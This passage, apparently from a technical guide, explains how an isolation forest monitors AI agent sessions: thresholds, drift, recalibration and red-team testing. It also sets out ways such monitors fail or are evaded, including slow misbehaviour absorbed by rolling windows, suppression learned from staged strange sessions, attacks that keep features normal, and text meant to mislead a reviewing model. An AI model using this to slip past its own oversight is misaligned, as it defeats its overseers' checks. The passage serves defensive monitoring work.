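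The procedure also can't run until all of the day's tail probabilities are in, which is too late for a high alert that needs a response within 15 minutes. Running it every hour is quicker, but then the 10% target applies to each hour separately. In an hour with no harmful sessions, any flag is a false discovery, so up to one such hour in ten could produce false alarms. Over a whole day, the share of flags that are false alarms could be well above 10%.

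Online methods decide whether to flag each session as it arrives. A typical method starts with an error budget, subtracts a little for each session and adds some back after each flag. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these methods are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later tail probabilities. If the company spread a budget of 0.1 evenly over a day's 100,000 sessions, a session would need a tail probability of 0.000001 or less to be flagged.

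Newer online methods try to recover some of the lost power. *e-GAI* (2025) replaces tail probabilities with e-values, another measure of evidence. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) uses feedback on earlier decisions. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also assumes that the true label becomes known after each decision. In an illustration with 20 images, its method made eight discoveries, one of them false, while three earlier online methods made none. Twenty images are far too few to show that the method works in general, and the company would not get such complete feedback, because nobody reads most of the sessions the monitor doesn't flag.

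The company could sensibly use fixed tail probabilities for urgent alerts and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a loose false discovery rate target, for the daily review list.

### Alert budgets and grouping

An alert budget fixes the number of alerts instead of the error rate. If reviewers have 20 hours a day and each alert takes ten minutes, they can read 120 alerts, so the monitor sends them the 120 highest-ranked sessions. Only ten sessions deserve attention, so precision can't exceed about 8%. The workload is predictable, but the monitor drops alerts on bad days and sends weak ones on quiet days. One incident with 700 similar sessions could also use up the whole budget. The company can reduce these risks by limiting how much of the budget one customer can use, exempting high-severity alerts, and recording how many alerts the budget excluded.

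Grouping duplicates saves the most work when one cause produces many alerts. The faulty script from earlier ran about 1,000 nearly identical sessions a day, which could become one alert with a count of 1,000. The company might group sessions that share a customer, a task type and the same unusual features. But a harmful session could end up in a harmless group and be missed. A reviewer who opens five of 1,000 sessions at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing any particular one. Sessions that include one of the listed acts, such as deleting backups, should therefore always stay separate.

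### A second review

A second stage can check each alert by reading the underlying records, whereas the forest uses only counts drawn from them. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,008 alerts from the first example, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps seven of the eight real ones. People would then receive about 57 alerts, and precision would rise from 0.8% to about 12%. At ten minutes per alert, their review would take nine and a half hours instead of 168.

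The company has to measure that 95% on sessions the forest has already flagged, which are stranger than average and probably harder to judge. Henshaw and Karmakar got a good result with a language model, but it is weak evidence here because their model read descriptions written by people rather than raw sessions. A raw session may also contain text intended to mislead the reviewing model.

The number of tokens the second model must read depends on which sessions the forest flags. If it reads as many tokens as the agent did, reviewing 1,008 ordinary sessions would take about 42 million tokens, compared with 4.2 billion for 100,000. But reviewing 300 migrations would take 2.9 billion, cancelling most of that reduction. The model could read only the parts of a migration around blocked actions and external requests, but it might miss something elsewhere.

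### Feedback from reviewers

Reviewers can reduce future false alarms by recording why they dismissed each alert instead of only labeling it a "false alarm". If half of the 192 daily false alarms turn out to be migrations, a separate forest for migrations could remove most of those 96.

The company can also suppress alerts that match earlier dismissals, but attackers can exploit this. According to Axelsson, a known problem with anomaly detection is that an attacker can teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. A customer could run harmless but strange sessions until reviewers suppress them, then hide a harmful one among them. Each suppression should therefore cover only one customer and task type and expire after a few weeks. Reviewers should also keep reading a random sample of the suppressed sessions.

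### Explaining a flag

A reviewer who knows which features raised the score can decide faster where to look. SHAP, which works with many kinds of model, takes the difference between a session's score and the average score and assigns each feature a share of it. DIFFI, which is specific to isolation forests, rates features by how close to the top of the trees they isolate anomalies.

ExIFFI, the method of Arcudi and colleagues, also works with slanted cuts. It follows the session down each tree and gives a feature more weight when a split on it puts the session on the smaller side. For example, the weight might be the number of sessions in the group divided by the number on the session's side. A split on tool calls that separates the migration from 255 other sessions would then have a weight of 256, and one that divides the group in half would have a weight of 2. When a slanted cut combines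 several features, each gets a share of the weight that depends on how strongly it affects the cut's direction.

Arcudi and colleagues compared explanation methods by selecting features with each method's ranking, then measuring how well anomaly detection worked with those features. ExIFFI did best on eight of 11 real datasets. This is evidence that ExIFFI identifies the features the detector relies on, but the test did not involve reviewers, so it does not show that the explanations help people make better decisions.

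Decision predicate graphs explain the whole forest instead of one session. In *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest*, each node is a feature with a direction, such as "tool calls above the split value", and each link shows how often records pass from one condition to the next. Each node's score shows whether it leads mainly to flagged or unflagged records. Flagged records are rare, so they get extra weight. If the forest flagged 200 of 100,000 sessions, each flagged session would count 500 times. The graph could show the company that long duration leads to most of its flags, which would suggest changing that feature.

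None of these methods can determine whether a session was harmful. If explanations cut the time spent on each of the 192 false alarms from ten minutes to four, they would save about 19 hours a day, but reviewers might dismiss real cases too quickly. Before installing any of these tools, the company could show each number in the record beside the median for the same task type, which may be enough explanation when only one or two numbers are unusual.

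## Detecting drift and deciding when to refit

A calibrated threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only while new sessions resemble those in the calibration set. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of behaviour records. It means that old and new records are no longer exchangeable, so the intended rate may no longer hold. Drift can be harmless, or it can be the misconduct the company wants to catch, so the company should find the cause before it adjusts the monitor.

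### What changes under a deployed model

The example company causes some drift itself when it switches to a new model version, adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every session). For example, a new instruction to run the tests after every edit would increase tool calls, failed calls and duration in nearly every session.

Customers cause drift too. Suppose migrations get the highest scores and a third of them are high or medium alerts. If the number of migrations rises from 300 to 1,000 a day, those alerts rise from 100 to about 333 a day, even though each migration looks the same as before.

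A change in logging can look like a change in behaviour. If a new version of the logger counts three attempts at the same call as one, the number of failed calls drops across the whole service, even though the agents work as before.

Changes made by the model's provider are harder to trace. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier. Providers announce such changes, if at all, in documentation that they can edit at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address customers send requests to, and cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. An ordinary session in the running example needs about 15 requests,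 so if errors affected 16% of requests at random, 93% of sessions would include at least one.

### Measured changes in language models

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several cases. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Most measurements of such changes use answers to questions, so they are indirect evidence about agents.

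A model's behavior can drift even when its exact version is fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August runs of one fixed checkpoint. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in all of the August runs. For an agent, such a change would show up in the number of output tokens. If a run with reasoning uses twice as many tokens as one without, the average rises by 26%, with no change in what the agent does for the customer.

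*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on the same GPT-4o endpoint with the same protocol. Its measure of coupling, the effect under study, averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the software that records or parses the answers can also produce exact zeros. A company that finds a column of zeros in its behaviour records should check that software first.

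Slower drift is easily confused with ordinary variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items day after day. For presidential actions, the scores that Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus gave 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Most of that difference appeared within one day, and it grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points by the 25th. The same models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, so replacing the model would have changed the scores more than letting 25 days pass.

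Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they also found that a single version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes 20 or 30 runs of each prompt in three modes. Only the first, which repeats the prompt exactly, resembles a null test, because the other two make small changes to the wording or feed the previous answer back into the next prompt.

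Kaplan also fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice. The resulting shift was concentrated in a few dimensions, such as compliance with harmful requests, so an overall score across all the questions would have missed it. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that tests its agent in one reasoning setting and runs it in another could miss the change.

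### How drift changes the size of each class

Suppose the company converts each tail probability to a number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve, so that 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 become 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. If a change then raises every session's score by half a standard deviation, the cuts lie only 1.83, 2.59 and 3.22 standard deviations above the new mean.

| Planned share of sessions above the cut | Share after the shift | Increase |
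|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

The most severe class grows by the largest factor, because the normal curve falls more steeply further out in the tail. If classes were assigned by score alone, normal traffic would produce 64 high alerts a day instead of 10, 416 medium alerts instead of 90, and about 2,900 low alerts instead of 900. The high and medium alerts would take 101 hours of work a day instead of 20.

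A wider spread of scores has a similar effect. If the average score stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 10%, the share of scores above the lowest cut rises by 70%, and high alerts rise to 3.6 times their planned number.

Downward drift in scores is easier to overlook. If the scores of normal traffic fall by half a standard deviation, that traffic produces only about one high alert a day. Reviewers would probably welcome fewer alerts, but the scores of harmful sessions may have fallen as well.

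### Why an isolation forest may barely react

These figures apply only if the scores move, and a change in the features does not always move an isolation forest's scores by much. The best evidence for this comes from cloud servers. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (Islam and Miranskyy, 2026) compared an isolation forest with four neural networks that reconstruct their input (GRU, TCN, Transformer and TSMixer). It used 29 subsets of four collections, which range from single measurements, such as an application's crash rate, to an IBM Cloud service with over 100,000 features.

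Each detector was trained on the first 70% of every series, with a tenth of that part held back for setting thresholds, and tested on the last 30%. All detectors used the same alarm rule, which compares the average anomaly score in a short recent window with the mean and standard deviation in a longer one, and flags the moment if the difference is improbably large. A perfect detector scores 100, one that never raises an alarm scores 0, and false alarms can push the score far below zero.

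| Subset | GRU | TSMixer | Transformer | TCN | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exathlon, app 9 | −7,929 | −3,235 | −6,648 | −8,292 | 47 |
| Exathlon, app 1 | −39 | −195 | −295 | −190 | 98 |
| Exathlon, app 8 | −127 | −408 | −197 | −90 | 0 |
| Exathlon, app 5 | 62 | 48 | 60 | 63 | 0 |
| Microsoft, purchase rate | 48 | 63 | 44 | 48 | 0 |

Exathlon contains records of computing jobs with deliberately injected faults, with about 2,280 measurements at each time step. In app 9, the records moved steadily away from the training data's average, even outside the labelled anomalies. The networks' errors rose as the records shifted, and false alarms far outnumbered correct detections. The isolation forest raised few alarms during the shift.

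Much of the contrast arises because small shifts across many features add up in a squared distance but not in an isolation forest score. If 2,283 independent features all shift by 0.3 of their standard deviation, the squared distance of a typical record from the old average rises by about three of its own standard deviations. With twelve features, it rises by only about 0.2. A path through an isolation tree uses at most eight splits with standard settings, each on one feature, so small shifts across thousands of features cannot add up. Even in a single feature, the score hardly changes near the middle of the data. With 256 evenly spaced reference values, moving a record half a standard deviation up from the middle raises its score from 0.480 to 0.483.

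The same insensitivity makes the forest miss real events. Of the 29 subsets, 23 contained anomalies in the test period. The isolation forest scored above zero on six of these, compared with 11 for GRU. It scored exactly zero on 14, which usually means it raised no alarms. According to Islam and Miranskyy, the forest avoided a poor result in app 9 by largely suppressing detections, although true anomalies were present. Under their scoring system, a detector that raises no alarms scores higher than one that finds the anomalies but also raises many false alarms. They ran no tests of statistical significance.

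In the running example, suppose a new model version makes the ordinary session contact four hosts instead of two. Four is well within the reference range, so the scores barely change and the number of alerts stays about the same, even though the agents now contact an extra 200,000 hosts a day. A steady number of alerts is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has stayed the same, and the company has to test the features as well as the scores to catch changes like this.

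### Tests for a change in distribution

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of values, such as last month's scores and today's. Let F(s) be the share of values no higher than s. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

Statistical significance is a bad reason to refit, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect shifts too small to matter. Shifting a normal curve by half a standard deviation gives D = 0.20. With 100,000 sessions on each of two days, D exceeds about 0.006 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test can detect a shift of as little as 0.015 of a standard deviation. That shift would raise high alerts from 10 a day to 10.6, which no reviewer would notice.

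The true limit is also higher than 0.006, because sessions from one customer resemble each other and the formula assumes all sessions are independent. A null test solves both problems. The company can calculate D for pairs of ordinary past days that fall on the same weekday, and investigate only when today's value is clearly larger than the values for those pairs.

The population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models, measures the size of a shift instead of its significance. The operator divides the old values into bins, often ten bins with a tenth of the records each, and calculates

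PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

After the half-standard-deviation shift, the top bin holds 21.7% of sessions instead of 10% and contributes 0.117 × ln(2.17), or 0.091, to the index. The total across all ten bins is 0.24. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. By that rule this shift is not major, although it has multiplied the high alerts by 6.4. Even an index just below 0.1, which counts as stable, can accompany more than three times as many high alerts. The usual limits suit decisions about the middle of a distribution, so they can miss important changes in the upper tail, which determines the severity classes.

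Neither measure is good at finding incidents, so the company should count alerts to find incidents and use the distribution tests to find drift. If 100 of the day's 100,000 sessions move from the middle of the distribution to the very top, D changes by at most 0.001, which is far too little for the test to detect, but the number of high alerts rises from 10 to 110.

### Telling drift from an incident

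Once something has moved, the company can narrow down the cause by checking how many sessions moved, when, and in which columns.

| Cause | Sessions that move | Timing | Typical columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Nearly all that use it | From the rollout | Tokens, duration, tool calls |
| New tool | Those that use the tool | From the launch, growing with adoption | Different tools, hosts |
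| New mix of users | Overall figures move, but each task type stays the same | Over days or weeks | Depends on the new users |
| Logging change | All that pass through the new logger | Within minutes | Often one, by a constant factor or to zero |
| Incident | Those of a few customers or one job | Any time | Often blocked actions, failed calls or hosts |

The next step is to check the release log for a change at the same time. This works best if each behaviour record is labelled with the model identifier, system prompt, tool list and logger version. These labels let someone compare sessions before and after each change, and they need not be features in the forest.

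A matching release explains the timing of a change but doesn't make it harmless. If a new model version starts probing for ways around its permissions, nearly all its sessions may move at the rollout, as in the first row of the table. Someone should read a sample of the sessions that moved before the company accepts the new behaviour as normal. If none of 50 randomly chosen sessions is harmful, the true share of harmful sessions could still be as high as 6%, so large changes justify reading more.

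The company's release log doesn't record unannounced updates by the supplier, but the company can detect them by running the same tasks every day in a test environment. If the test results change while the company's prompt, tools and logger stay the same, the model or the way the supplier serves it has probably changed. If the test results stay the same while live traffic changes, the customers are more likely the cause. Tasks that depend on live web pages are unsuitable because the pages change too.

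*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring, on such a fixed set, the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 5% of 1,000 tasks, and the old and new versions differ on 8%. The gap between these rates is about 2.7 standard errors, so the change is probably real. This measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, and *RADE* recommends also checking whether the answers are correct. For agents, the company could also compare the twelve columns task by task, which would show the two extra hosts at once.

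### Recalibrating and refitting

The mildest response is to keep the forest and replace the calibration set. The company scores a day of new traffic with the old trees and recalculates the tail probabilities, which brings the 64 high alerts back to ten. This works if the forest still ranks sessions sensibly after the change. It doesn't help if many sessions now lie beyond the reference range, where the forest can no longer separate them.

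Recalibration restores the planned class sizes whatever caused them to change. Suppose 2% of sessions under a new model version misbehave and score above all the others. If the company recalibrates on a day of this traffic, the 2,000 misbehaving sessions fill all three classes, and about 1,000 of them produce no alert. The dashboard would look normal, so the company has to do the reading before it recalibrates.

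Refitting on a rolling window replaces the trees as well. The company could fit a new forest every night on the latest two weeks of records. One day after a rollout, the new behaviour makes up a fourteenth of the window, or about 18 of the 256 records in a typical subsample. After a week it makes up half. The forest adapts without anyone identifying the cause, but it also adapts to temporary changes. After a three-day promotion ends, its unusual traffic stays in the window for another two weeks.

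Fitting a separate forest for each model version avoids mixing old and new behaviour. If the company first sends 5% of its traffic to the new version, it collects 15,000 sessions in three days, enough for 9,999 calibration records and about 5,000 for fitting. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes compatibility gates for this stage, which automatically block an update until it meets set safety and performance standards. This requires the company to control the date of the switch, which it can't do when the supplier updates the model without notice. Because a forest fitted only on the new version treats whatever that version does as normal, the company should also score the trial sessions with the old forest and compare the columns directly.

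### Streaming methods

Streaming detectors update themselves as records arrive. Cao, Xiang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to train a first model, score new records, run a drift detector alongside, and update the model when the detector reports a change. iForestASD, for example, updates its isolation forest once the anomaly rate exceeds a threshold. This rule is dangerous for a safety monitor because an attack can itself cause the update. The example company handles about 4,200 sessions an hour and might normally flag eight of them. If an attack adds 1,000 strange sessions in an hour, the anomaly rate jumps to about a fifth and triggers a refit on data full of attacks. *Anomalies Detection Using Isolation in Concept-Drifting Data Streams* lists variants that look for changes in the scores or predictions instead, but an attack on that scale could trigger those as well.

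The robust random cut forest keeps a compact summary of the stream and can update it efficiently. In *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection on Streams*, Guha, Mishra and colleagues (2016) define an anomaly by how much a new point affects the rest of the data. If one cut separates a new session from 200 others, adding that session lengthens the path to each of the 200 by one split. They demonstrated the method on public datasets.

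Half-space trees fix their structure before any data arrive. Tan, Ting and Liu report in *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* that the trees need no restructuring as the stream changes, that time per record and memory stay constant, and that accuracy compared favourably with a leading method of the time. The trees require normal data for training. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* applies the idea to a modified isolation forest that splits each range in the middle and uses the data only to decide when to stop. The range can include values that the reference data never reached, but the operator has to choose it in advance. If the range for hosts runs from 0 to 1,024, the tree splits it at 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32, so only the fifth split on that column separates a session with 40 hosts from one with five.

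Online isolation forest learns its splits from a sliding window. As *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) explains, each node counts the recent records in its region. The node splits at random when the count exceeds a limit, which rises with depth, and the software merges regions again as old records leave the window. For a window of ω records, the score is

s = 2^(−average depth / log₂(ω/η))

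where η is a constant that adjusts the scale. With ω = 2,048 and η = 32, an average depth of six gives a score of 0.50 and an average depth of three gives 0.71. In tests on real datasets, the method was about as accurate as other online detectors and came close to offline ones with periodic refits, at a lower computing cost.

The window length matters more than the choice among these methods. The example company handles about 69 sessions a minute, so a window of 2,048 records covers about half an hour. Overnight migrations would look new every evening, and an hour-long attack would start to look normal before it ended. A two-week window avoids this, but then the streaming method has little advantage over a nightly refit, which runs quickly on an ordinary computer. We know of no published comparison of these methods on agent sessions.

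### How a rolling window absorbs slow misbehaviour

A rolling window compares today's sessions only with recent ones, so it can miss any change that is slow enough. Suppose misbehaviour raises the scores by 0.02 of a standard deviation a day, measured against the original data. The middle of a two-week window is about a week in the past, so a monitor refitted and recalibrated every night measures a shift of only about 0.15 of a standard deviation and raises about 18 high alerts a day instead of ten. The alert rate stays the same however long the drift continues. After 90 days, the total shift is 1.8 standard deviations, and a monitor that still used the original reference data would raise about 2,700 high alerts a day, if its scores kept following the normal curve.

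Misbehaviour can also become more common without getting any worse, which can lower the severity class each case receives. Suppose the misbehaving sessions outscore all normal ones, and the calibration set contains them at their current rate. About half of them score above a typical one, so its tail probability is about half their share of traffic. Once there are more than 20 such sessions a day, a typical one no longer counts as high. Above 200 a day it falls below medium, and above 2,000 it produces no alert.

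To limit this, the company can keep a fixed, vetted reference set beside the rolling window. It might save 20,000 sessions from a period it understands well, have reviewers read the few hundred highest-scoring sessions and a random sample, and remove any harmful ones. It then fits and calibrates a second forest on this set and leaves that forest unchanged. Each new session gets two tail probabilities, one from each forest.

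If a session is unusual against both the fixed set and the past two weeks, the ordinary response for its class applies. If it is unusual only against the past two weeks, it may involve something that used to be common, such as a tool that most customers have stopped using. A session that is unusual only against the fixed set is the most informative case, because slow change produces this pattern. Such sessions will also accumulate for innocent reasons as the product develops, so they shouldn't wake the engineer on call. A reviewer could read a sample of them every week and track their daily number.

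When reviewers decide that a change is legitimate, the company can add some of the sessions they read to the vetted set and record who approved the change and why. Without this step, the fixed forest would eventually flag most of the traffic, and people would ignore its alerts. The additions should be deliberate and fairly rare, because a vetted set that grows a little every night turns back into a rolling window.

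Vetting can also miss rare misbehaviour. If 0.02% of the saved sessions contain a subtle kind, a random sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including one. An isolation forest reacts weakly to small shifts in many features, so the company should also compare each column of the fixed set directly with the same column in current traffic, for example once a month, even if neither forest raises more alerts than usual.

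## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A forest can have sensible features, calibration and severity classes and still miss the sessions that matter. The company can find out only by testing the monitor on incidents it already understands. Researchers have published few such tests on AI agents, and in most of the tests they planted the incidents themselves. The results still suggest which kinds of misconduct a forest is likely to miss.

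### An isolation forest on agent-built screens

In the test closest to this task, *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) ran an isolation forest on screens that an agent builds for its user. The agent sends a structured description of buttons, forms and data sources, and ordinary software draws the screen from it. Someone who tampers with the description can put a harmless label on a button that deletes the user's account.

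The researchers generated 3,000 benign descriptions for five uses, such as booking and online shopping, and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering benign ones. They turned each description into 18 numbers, including the number of components, the depth of nesting and the number of suspicious keywords. They fitted the detectors on 3,200 descriptions and tested them on the other 800.

The isolation forest had 300 trees and used scikit-learn's fixed cutoff of 0.5. Uddin and Hajira compared it with an autoencoder fitted only on benign descriptions, and with a random forest, which learned from the labels. The isolation forest's false alarms can be calculated from its published precision.

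| Method | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 87 | 28 | 0.757 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 148 | 3 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

The isolation forest missed 113 attacks. Uddin and Hajira explain that it mainly catches extreme values, so it doesn't detect an attack whose features all lie inside the normal range. For example, changing one label on a screen with 20 components barely affects any of the 18 features. Even the feature designed for this attack rises only to 0.05, because it divides the number of mismatched buttons by the number of components. A rule that flags any mismatch would not depend on the number of components, but the researchers did not test one.

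The setup also put the forest at a disadvantage. A quarter of its fitting data were attacks, which could mask one another, while the autoencoder's contained none.

Uddin and Hajira describe results by type of attack only for the random forest, and only in words.

| Attack | Number in the data | What it changes | Random forest's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout abuse | 75 | Adds 6 to 12 layers and 15 to 40 filler components | Caught all in the test set |
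| Phishing | 232 | Adds fields for passwords or card numbers | Reliable |
| Data leakage | 228 | Connects a display to an internal data source | Missed sources without suspicious names |
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Moves an approval ahead of the required checks | Middling |
| Manipulative interface | 207 | Puts a harmless label on a destructive button | Worst |

The isolation forest was trained without labels, so it probably did at least as poorly on the last type. The perfect result for layout abuse comes from only about 15 test cases, so the true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

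### When counts reveal a failure

Solomon and colleagues tested their monitor, LumiMAS, on seven multi-agent applications. For each application, they trained it on more than 2,000 normal runs and tested it on 200 other runs, half of which contained a failure. They repeated the tests with five seeds. Their detectors are autoencoders, one of which uses only counts and running times, much like the behaviour records in the running example, while another uses only the meaning of the text.

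| Failure | Caught from counts | False alarms from counts | Caught from text | False alarms from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with planted instructions | 97% | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| Malicious user instructions | 83% | 40% | 87% | 23% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 13% | 63% | 20% |
| Bias | 63% | 46% | 67% | 44% |
| Poisoned database | 80% | 75% | 71% | 28% |

The planted web page led the agent to follow one deceptive link after another, which raised the agent's counts. The poisoned database changed what the agents read without increasing their activity much, and the counts were nearly useless for detecting it. The detector flagged 80% of the poisoned runs but also 75% of the normal ones.

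A detector that combined counts and text took 0.06 seconds per decision and had an average false-alarm rate of 27%. A language model then classified the suspect runs and removed about 60% of the false alarms, which would still leave the example company with almost 11,000 false alarms a day. Solomon and colleagues chose their thresholds using labelled failures, which a new service wouldn't have.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found a similar limit even for classifiers that learn from labels. The main dataset has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the arguments the agent sent to its tools, the tools' responses, or both. A classifier that saw only the tool names, the length of each response and a code computed from the arguments had an AUROC of 0.64. With vectors of the text, the AUROC was 0.92, but the classifier still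 caught only 37% of the attacks that changed the arguments alone, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and responses.

Zavrak did not test an isolation forest. The example company's records contain some useful numbers that Zavrak's did not, such as counts of blocked actions, but a forest trained without labels is unlikely to do well on attacks that don't change any of those numbers.

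*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) reports a more favourable result for an isolation forest fitted on normal runs of a stock-market application and a research-writing application. The isolation forest scored between 0.87 and 0.97, while a supervised random forest scored between 0.93 and nearly 1. However, more than 60% of the runs were anomalous, so flagging every run would have caught every anomaly with a precision above 60%. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the forest would perform in a service where one session in 10,000 deserves attention.

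Some failures are omissions, where the agent did not do something it should have. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. A second review by a language model may not help much either. The paper cites a study that tested five models as judges, with five prompting strategies, on agents that had failed but appeared to succeed. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

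### Rules about order and context

In *TraceAegis*, Liu and colleagues used software to learn which tool calls normally follow one another and under what conditions. On the healthcare agent, their best version had a precision of 0.967 and caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs. These figures imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal runs. This version also caught 148 of 150 runs where the calls came in a familiar order but their content did not fit, such as a foot complaint sent to the wrong department.

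Liu and colleagues also tested the monitor at a technology company whose staff attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. In one attack, hidden instructions in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification step. A forest given only totals could not detect this, because only the order of the steps changed. They give no false-alarm rate for the company test, and in the main experiment they generated both the normal and the abnormal runs.

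*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) compares isolation forests with hand-written rules. Hoang simulated staff opening patients' records at eight healthcare providers and planted 99 anomalies in about 500 sessions and 200 in about 1,000. The rules flag access without a referral, more than 14 days after discharge, or outside a person's usual shift, as well as extreme session lengths and rapid repeated access.

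On the smaller dataset, the rules caught every anomaly with a precision of about 0.85 according to the abstract, but caught none according to the results section. The forest caught about 23% of the anomalies. On the larger dataset, the rules caught about 48% and the forest about 9%, although more than 90% of the forest's flags were correct.

The forest's figures are also hard to reconcile with its settings. Hoang set the contamination to the known share of anomalies, about 20%, but the figures for the larger dataset imply that the forest flagged only about 2% of sessions. Even without these problems, the comparison would favour the rules, because the rules repeat the definitions Hoang used to plant the anomalies. The comparison therefore can't show whether rules or forests are better, but it does show why someone who didn't write the rules should write the test cases.

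### What is wrong with general benchmarks

In *AegisUI*, *LumiMAS*, *TraceAegis* and Hoang's study, the researchers who chose the detector also created most of the failures and their labels. Such tests can show whether a kind of misconduct affects the chosen features, but not how often it would occur in a live service or how many unusual but harmless events would occur alongside it.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately simple detector to illustrate a different weakness in larger public benchmarks. For each feature, the detector finds the lowest and highest 5% of the training values. A record's score is the share of its features that fall in those extremes.

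Röchner and colleagues ranked five detectors by AUROC on each dataset in the ADBench collection. The isolation forest had the second-best average rank, slightly ahead of two neural-network methods and a one-class support vector machine, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the other four detectors. It also fails on an easy case, a single point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of that point's coordinates is extreme. An average over many unrelated datasets does not reveal this kind of failure.

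Röchner and colleagues recommend grouping applications into scenarios with similar technical requirements, such as the type and proportion of anomalies, the number of features and the time available for a decision. Researchers would then choose measures for each scenario, which could account for the severity and variety of the anomalies found. In the example company's scenario, the data would be an unlabelled table of twelve features with far fewer than 1% anomalies, and attackers may try to look normal.

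One objection to separate scenarios is that they would split the field into small benchmarks and let researchers choose measures that favor their own method. Röchner and colleagues reply that the scenario should determine the measures before anyone compares methods. This rule is just as useful inside a company, where the team that built the monitor often has a stake in launching it.

### Replaying past traffic in time order

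If the example company has stored eight weeks of records, it can fit the forest on the first two weeks, calibrate on the next day and score the remaining traffic in order, refitting and recalibrating as often as it would in live use. Every calculation must use only information that was available at the time. For instance, the rarity of a tool should depend only on earlier sessions.

A random split would include next month's tools and customers in the forest's training data, so the false-alarm rate would look too steady. Zavrak measured a related mistake, putting sessions from the same tasks in both the training and test data. This raised the AUROC of the classifier without text from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could learn which tools went with which tasks. A forest has no labels to memorise, but the company should still keep some customers and task types out of the reference data and check results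 on them separately.

### Inserting known incidents

Past incidents make the most realistic test cases, but the company will have few. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, can stage more by running the actual agent in a test environment with planted instructions, faulty tools or excessive permissions. The logger then records each session as usual. Editing the numbers in an old record is quicker, but it tests only whether the forest detects the edits the tester thought of.

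A test environment can make sessions look strange for reasons unrelated to the misconduct. The red team should therefore run the same tasks there without the attack. If the forest flags these control sessions as often as the staged incidents, it is detecting the test environment rather than the misconduct.

Comparing each incident with its control also shows whether the records contain any evidence of the incident. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, warns that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. If an incident changes none of the twelve numbers, no threshold will catch it, and the company needs another feature or a rule.

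The red team should grade the severity of each incident by its possible damage before anyone sees the scores. It should also stage conspicuous and quiet versions of the same incident, such as an agent that copies a customer's files in 500 requests and one that copies them in a single archive. Both can do the same damage, but only the first is likely to raise many counts. Incidents should occur early and late, in short and long sessions.

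With 40 incidents at each of three severity grades, the company could insert about three a day into the last six weeks of replayed traffic, few enough to leave the daily alert budget and the calibration almost unchanged. Forty per grade is still a small sample, so if the monitor catches 22 of the 40 at one grade, its true detection rate for that grade could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%.

### Comparing methods and seeds

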